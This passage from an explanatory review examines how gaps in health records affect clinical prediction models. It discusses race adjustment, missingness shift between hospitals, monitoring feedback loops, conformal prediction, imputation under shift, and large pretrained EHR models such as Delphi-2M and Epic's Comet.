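Those who favor removing race reply that a model should use the factors race stands for. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend considering social and environmental factors. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) offers a procedure for finding individual factors that explain the differences between groups and testing whether equations built on them can match the race-adjusted ones. In the cancer study, however, even after Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson added education, income and insurance, reported family history still predicted cancer better for White participants.

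Removing race also doesn't remove assumptions about it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compared the new race-averaged lung function equations with the old race-specific ones. If the old equations predicted that a healthy White person would breathe out 3.5 liters in one second and a Black person of the same age, sex and height 3.0 liters, the new ones would predict about 3.3 liters for both. This amounts to assuming that harmful exposures cause 62 percent of the gap. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), including Jones from the 2020 article, find that the intuitive way of removing race did not eliminate bias in any of the four scenarios they analyzed, often because past corrections and biases remain in the data.

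The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Vyas and colleagues ask clinicians to judge whether a correction is likely to relieve or worsen inequities. The kidney correction fails that test because it made Black patients look healthier, while the cancer adjustment could pass because it would offer screening to more of them.

For informative presence, it is most useful to ask whether the gaps are in the inputs or the label. If an input is poorly recorded in one group but the outcome is reliable, as with cancers reported to a registry, adding group membership as an input lets the model learn that a missing entry is less reassuring for that group. If the label is incomplete, the model instead learns from group membership who gets diagnosed, as in Yan's simulations. The same applies to insurance and other access variables. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson agree that race adjustment may not help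 a model trained on a biased label.

### Declining to answer when the record is thin

A model can also withhold a prediction when it is unsure, but Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *One Score, Two Decisions* that this can exclude patients with sparse records. They studied software that compares a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, with profiles of 8,553 diseases and ranks the matches. The software marks its top match as confident when the gap between the top two scores is large. Among patients with very rare diseases, it ranked the right diagnosis first for 81.0 percent of the tenth with the largest gaps.

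None of the 217 sampled patients with one or two recorded findings got the mark, while 24.6 percent of patients with more than 15 findings did. Yet the first suggestion was right for 19.4 percent of the 217, not much less than the 24.0 percent for patients with 8 to 11 findings. The gap between scores grows with the number of findings, so the rule partly measures how much a clinician wrote down. Removing this dependence lowered the accuracy of the marked suggestions from 81.0 to 70.7 percent.

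The patients came from published case reports, and a short list of findings can result from an early visit as well as from poor access. The software would still show every patient's list of possible diseases, but a missing mark can do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model at all, because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. A hospital could instead label such a patient "too little information" and have staff ask questions or order a test.

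### People with no record at all

Statistical corrections cost little, but like chart searches, they work only on people already in the data. Linking insurance claims can add insured people who get care elsewhere. A random sample of a hospital's patients leaves out everyone who isn't a patient there.

To reach people with no health record, a health system needs a list from outside health care, such as home addresses, and an offer that doesn't depend on a risk score. Area death rates could help decide where to start, since they include people who never saw a doctor. Wu and colleagues mention free check-ups and an insurer's yearly home visits, but the visits are only for the insurer's members, and the paper doesn't test any of these programs. They describe community outreach as less specific than their method, but that is an advantage for people with no record, because there is no data to target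 them with.

The Oregon health insurance lottery is the closest thing to a trial of such an offer, because it selected people without regard to their records. The coverage led to more visits and less depression. But the lottery offered insurance rather than a visit or a test, and it reached only people who had signed up for a waiting list.

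## Do the corrections hold at a new hospital, after care changes, or in much larger models?

A hospital that buys a risk model usually gets one trained on other hospitals' records. If the model uses missing indicators, it depends on how clinicians at those hospitals decided whom to test. The buyer's clinicians may decide differently, and may change their habits once they start using the model.

### Missingness shift

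Missingness shift means the rates of missing data, or the reasons for it, differ between the training data and the place or time of use. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 11 percent had an event such as a heart attack, but a model with a missing indicator correctly predicted a 5 percent risk for the untested patients. Suppose a second hospital's patients are just as ill overall, but its laboratory opens only on certain days, so whether a patient gets the test has nothing to do with their health. There, 11 percent of the untested patients will have an event, but the model will still predict 5 percent.

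*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this problem from two better-known ones. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example because the new hospital treats older people. In concept shift, the link between inputs and outcome changes, for example because a new treatment prevents deaths. In clinical presence shift, the paper's name for this problem, the patients and their illnesses stay the same, and only what staff record and when they record it changes. But a model has only the recorded values, so to a developer this looks like a change in both the patients and the link to the outcome.

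The problem is harder when the data don't mark which values are missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022), by Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, addresses this case. According to *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026), by Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso, that paper shows that a change in missingness alone can break the assumptions behind standard methods for adapting a model to new data.

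A standard correction can fail at a new hospital that records diagnoses less completely. Suppose that diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack from 2 to 10 percent, and that 200 of every 1,000 patients have it at each of two hospitals. The first hospital records the diagnosis for 160 of them and the second for 100. Among patients without a diabetes code, the risk is 2.4 percent at the first hospital and 2.9 percent at the second, where more of them have unrecorded diabetes. The correction gives more weight to the first hospital's patients without a code, so that the share with a code matches the second hospital's. But a model trained on the reweighted records still learns a risk of 2.4 percent for patients without a code, which is too low for the second hospital.

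### When clinicians know what the model uses

A model can also cause missingness shift at the hospital that supplied its training data. Groenwold, in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020), gives the example of a general practitioner who doesn't measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient seems at low risk. In the records, a missing cholesterol value then predicts good health. Once the practice adopts a model that includes cholesterol, the doctor knows the value matters and may start to measure it in everyone, or for new reasons, so that a missing value no longer means what it did in the training data.

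Groenwold simulated the consequences with 20,000 artificial patients and two predictors of illness. The record could contain the first predictor but never the second, which represents a doctor's unrecorded impression. Doctors mostly measured the first predictor in patients with high values of both, so about half of the patients had no recorded value for it. Groenwold trained models on these patients and applied the models to 20,000 new patients under four patterns of measurement. The average error in the table is the predicted risk minus the true risk.

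| Measurement after the model is in use | Missing indicator: AUC | Missing indicator: average error | Multiple imputation: AUC | Multiple imputation: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 points | 0.622 | −0.5 points |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | +10.4 points | 0.663 | −4.2 points |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | −2.4 points | 0.663 | −4.3 points |
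| Nobody measured | 0.500 | −15.1 points | Not possible | Not possible |

When doctors kept their old measurement habits, the model with an indicator for missing values did better than a model trained and tested on complete data, which had an AUC of 0.663. The missing values carried information about the doctor's impression that the complete data lacked. When measurement became random, the indicator hurt performance, and the model did little better than chance.

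When doctors measured everyone, the indicator model overestimated risk by about 10 points, because it had learned what each value meant among patients who also looked ill. Leaving out the indicator did not prevent this error. Groenwold also trained a model without one, using only patients with a recorded value, and it made the same 10.4-point error. More testing would help patients who used to go untested, but the hospital would have to update the model.

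The simulation uses one artificial dataset, and it assumes rather than measures that doctors change their habits. Groenwold expects the change to depend on how the hospital presents the model. If software flags high-risk patients in the background, doctors may not know which inputs it uses and may keep ordering tests as before. A printed score chart lists the inputs, so doctors who fill it in will probably collect them.

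### When monitoring raises the score

Some models for hospital wards treat frequent measurement as a sign that a patient is getting worse. Sisk and colleagues describe a feedback loop in such models, crediting the observation to Alaa and colleagues, who developed one of them. A high score prompts staff to check the patient more often, and the extra checks raise the next score.

Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each measurement in the past 12 hours. A patient checked every two hours has six measurements and, say, a predicted risk of 11 percent. The ward checks anyone above 10 percent every hour, so 12 hours later the patient has 12 measurements and a predicted risk of 18 percent, even if every reading is the same as before. If the ward checks patients above 15 percent every half hour, the predicted risk rises to 43 percent after another 12 hours.

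A model's predictions can also change the care that gets recorded, as when low scores lead to less testing. Sisk and colleagues suggest that developers could include the effect of earlier predictions in the model, or use causal methods to separate the patient's condition from the staff's response to the score. They don't report testing either remedy.

### Should a model use the pattern or ignore it?

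Sisk and colleagues regard informative presence as an opportunity, because it can supply information that nobody wrote down. They recommend that hospitals regularly validate models that use it and update them if necessary. They think transfer needn't be a concern when a hospital uses a model in the setting where it was trained, although they also expect staff to record the model's inputs far more often once it is in use. They acknowledge that the literature is divided and that many of the methods they reviewed are designed to overcome informative presence instead of using it.

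Other researchers want to remove models' dependence on the missing-data pattern. StableMiss+, a method that Salvador and colleagues cite, is designed to discard associations with the pattern that are likely to change. Jeanselme and colleagues report that developers often leave the pattern out, hoping the model will work better elsewhere, but found little evidence that it does.

To test this, the researchers compared MIMIC-III patients whom the Boston hospital admitted to intensive care on weekdays with those it admitted at weekends. Weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients, perhaps because fewer doctors and laboratory staff were available. They trained each kind of model twice, once on weekday patients and once on an equally large group of weekend patients, and tested both versions on other weekend patients. They scored both with the C-index, a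 version of the AUC for survival times. The difference between the scores is the transfer loss, and the smaller it is, the closer the weekday model came to performing as well as the one trained on weekend patients.

The models predicted survival from 21 laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. One of them, DeepJoint, is a neural network designed for this problem. It predicts survival, the time until the next test, and which tests staff will order, so it has to learn how staff order tests as well as how ill the patient is.

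| Model | Uses the pattern of testing | Loss at 7 days | Loss at 30 days | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest results | No | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Hourly averages | No | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| All results in order | No | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Latest results and number of tests | Yes | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| All results, with older ones fading | Yes | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
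| All results, with indicators and time gaps | Yes | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| DeepJoint | Yes | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the pattern makes models transfer worse. Their table supports only the weaker claim that ignoring it didn't help. Overall, two of the models that used the pattern lost more performance in transfer than the three that ignored it. DeepJoint tied with the simpler model that took indicators and time gaps as inputs. The standard deviations are about 0.01, as large as most of the differences.

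A weekend is also a mild change, because the patients were in the same hospital under the same general practices. The researchers couldn't test a change of hospital or period, because the data come from one hospital and the public version has shuffled dates. Their mathematical argument for DeepJoint assumes a very small shift, an assumption they say is unlikely to hold between medical settings.

The evidence favors using the pattern of missing data when the model stays at the same hospital and clinicians keep the same habits. If testing becomes unrelated to illness, Groenwold's simulation favors multiple imputation. When the outcome is death, a hospital can use regular validation to find out which case it is in. Validation is less reliable when the outcome is a diagnosis, because the validation data have the same gaps as the training data.

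### Separate thresholds for patients with and without a measurement

A developer can leave the model unchanged and express its uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a predicted risk into a set of outcomes that should include the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90 percent. For a model that predicts death in hospital, death and survival each get a score of one minus their predicted probability. The developer calculates the score of the true outcome for each of 999 past patients and uses the 900th smallest score as a threshold. A new patient's set includes every outcome with a score at or below the threshold.

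If the threshold is 0.3 and the predicted risk of death is 8 percent, survival scores 0.08 and death scores 0.92, so the set contains only survival. At the same threshold, a predicted risk of 50 percent gives both outcomes a score of 0.5, so the set is empty.

The 90 percent is an average over all patients, so the sets could be right for 93 percent of patients with a recorded urine output but only 80 percent of those without one. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculated a separate threshold for each group. The study used one set of hospitals to find the measurement whose recording varied most between sites, and other hospitals to set the thresholds and test them.

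They tested this on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 American hospitals in the eICU database, and on 58,879 patients from six care units of the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. They used three types of model on each dataset, which gave six comparisons. In each, they measured how far the share of correct sets was from 90 percent in the group that was further off. Separate thresholds reduced this gap in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. The predicted risks stayed the same, so coverage improved but accuracy did not.

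The improvement mostly disappeared within individual hospitals in eICU.

| Model | Reduction in the gap, all patients pooled | Average reduction within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Boosted trees | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Neural network | 1.2 points | 0.04 points |

With boosted trees, separate thresholds slightly widened the average gap within hospitals. That reversal could be due to chance, and none of the three changes within hospitals was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

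Pooling hospitals hides errors that cancel out. If the sets are right for 86 percent of unmeasured patients at one hospital and 94 percent at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90 percent target, although each hospital misses it by four points. Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, which explains the reversal for boosted trees.

Separate thresholds also can't help if a missing measurement means something different at the new hospital. They correct for differences between patients with and without the measurement in the data used to set the thresholds, but not for later changes within either group. In five of the six comparisons, dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk worked better than dividing them by whether they had the measurement, even though You and colleagues measured the gaps in the groups with and without it.

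High overall coverage can also hide failures for the sickest patients. With boosted trees in eICU, the prediction sets included the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients but only 16 percent of those who died. Calibrating by both risk and outcome raised coverage among those who died to 91 percent. But 64 percent of patients then got a set with both outcomes, which staff can't use to predict whether the patient will live.

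### Filling gaps when the gaps change

Salvador and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether imputation works under missingness shift. Standard imputation tries to reproduce the missing value. Their method trains the imputation and the prediction model together, so that it fills each gap with whatever value leads to the best prediction, while a penalty keeps that value close to an ordinary estimate. They deleted values from 36 complete data sets and compared their method with the most accurate of five standard methods in each case.

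| Change from training to test data | Difference in accuracy | Share of cases in which the new method won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% missing to 30% missing | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 30% missing to 10% missing | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% missing to 50% missing | +14.3 points | 82% |
| MAR to MNAR | +15.4 points | 78% |
| MNAR to MAR | −2.7 points | 23% |

The new method was much better when the test data had far more gaps or were missing not at random, and slightly worse in most other cases. A hospital can easily check whether its data have more gaps than the training data, but it can't check whether they are missing not at random, the case where the method helps most.

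Only five of the 36 data sets were medical, and all the missing values were artificial. The comparison also left out missing-value indicators, the simplest alternative, so it doesn't show whether the new method is better than using them.

### Models pretrained on millions of records

Developers now pretrain large models on many patients' histories and then use one model for many tasks. These models treat a history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because a health record contains only what someone recorded, a model that predicts the next event perfectly has learned both who falls ill and whose illness a doctor writes down.

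*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on 402,799 UK Biobank participants that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its data combine participants' own reports, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Not every participant has data from every source, so some people lack a whole category of diagnoses for reasons unrelated to their health.

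Shmatko and colleagues found that the model had learned these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times as high for people who already had another hospital diagnosis as for people without one. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93 percent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high. Some of this difference is probably real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. The researchers think some of it is an artefact of the incomplete data, but they don't say how much.

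How people joined the cohort also affected the predictions. Nearly all participants enrolled between the ages of 40 and 70, and the data contain no deaths before enrollment. The recorded death rate therefore jumps from zero at enrollment, and a model can wrongly attribute the jump to whatever else the project recorded that day.

Researchers applied Delphi-2M without retraining to registry data on 1.93 million people in Denmark. Its average AUC was 0.67, only slightly below the 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. But the Danish diagnoses came from hospital admissions, so people who were ill and never went to hospital counted as healthy. AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted rates were too high or too low for Denmark.

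The researchers also checked the predictions by ethnicity and deprivation. Recorded disease in UK Biobank is more common among deprived participants and less common among white participants, and the model reproduced both trends. This is correct if the records are equally complete in all groups, but if one group has more undiagnosed illness, the model will reproduce that gap in diagnosis too.

Epic's Comet models are much larger, with up to a billion parameters, and were trained on 115 billion events. To estimate a risk, Comet simulates a patient's future many times and counts how often the event occurs. Diagnoses appear in these simulations as codes, as they do in the records, so even if the simulations matched the records perfectly, they would underestimate risk for people whose illnesses doctors often miss.

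Waxler and colleagues report that Comet gave well-calibrated predictions of how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital stays a patient would have in the next year. This is useful for planning staff and beds. It also shows that the model has learned how much care each person tends to use, which is affected by cost and distance.

Comet's early warnings are similarly hard to interpret. Waxler and colleagues followed patients through the year before a diagnosis of one of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts or nine rheumatic diseases. For most of these diseases, the largest model gave more than half of the patients at least a 10 percent risk by the last prediction before the diagnosis, and for most it flagged over a quarter of them weeks earlier. But the records may already contain tests that doctors ordered because they suspected the disease, and the researchers say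 their analysis doesn't separate early detection from a diagnostic workup already under way. If the warnings come mostly from the workup, they will do little for people whom no doctor is investigating.

A larger database helps with one problem. Epic's combines a patient's records from 310 health systems, so it includes care that a single hospital's records would miss. Larger models also predicted better on most tasks. But the improvement was in predicting the next recorded event, and a larger model can also learn the gaps in the records more precisely.

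Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that pretraining on raw records can build their gaps into the model, and that every tool based on it then inherits them. Zheng proposes screening the records for biased data before training and showing doctors a group of similar past patients, with their outcomes, alongside each prediction. The paper does not measure the effect. Showing similar patients may fail people with sparse records, since the most similar patients will often have sparse records too, with few recorded illnesses.

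Another approach is to leave missing values out of the model's input. Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, pretrained a small model on intensive-care data by hiding some recorded values and having it reconstruct them. The model uses neither imputation nor missing indicators. Its AUC for predicting death in MIMIC-IV was 0.877, compared with 0.867 for boosted trees, and the researchers report that it also transferred well to a second intensive-care data set with fewer kinds of measurement. The model can still learn from the pattern of testing, however, because its input shows which values staff recorded.

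None of these tests shows how a large pretrained model performs for people whose illness nobody recorded. Waxler and colleagues leave tests of Comet on later periods to future work. Like Shmatko and colleagues, they judged their disease predictions against recorded diagnoses and did not study what happens to the records once doctors act on the predictions.

UK Biobank's blood tests would allow a direct check of Delphi-2M. A researcher could test whether, among participants with no diabetes code at enrollment, the model predicts higher rates for those whose blood was already in the diabetes range. Shmatko and colleagues did compare the model with glycated hemoglobin at predicting diabetes diagnoses, and the single blood test did better.
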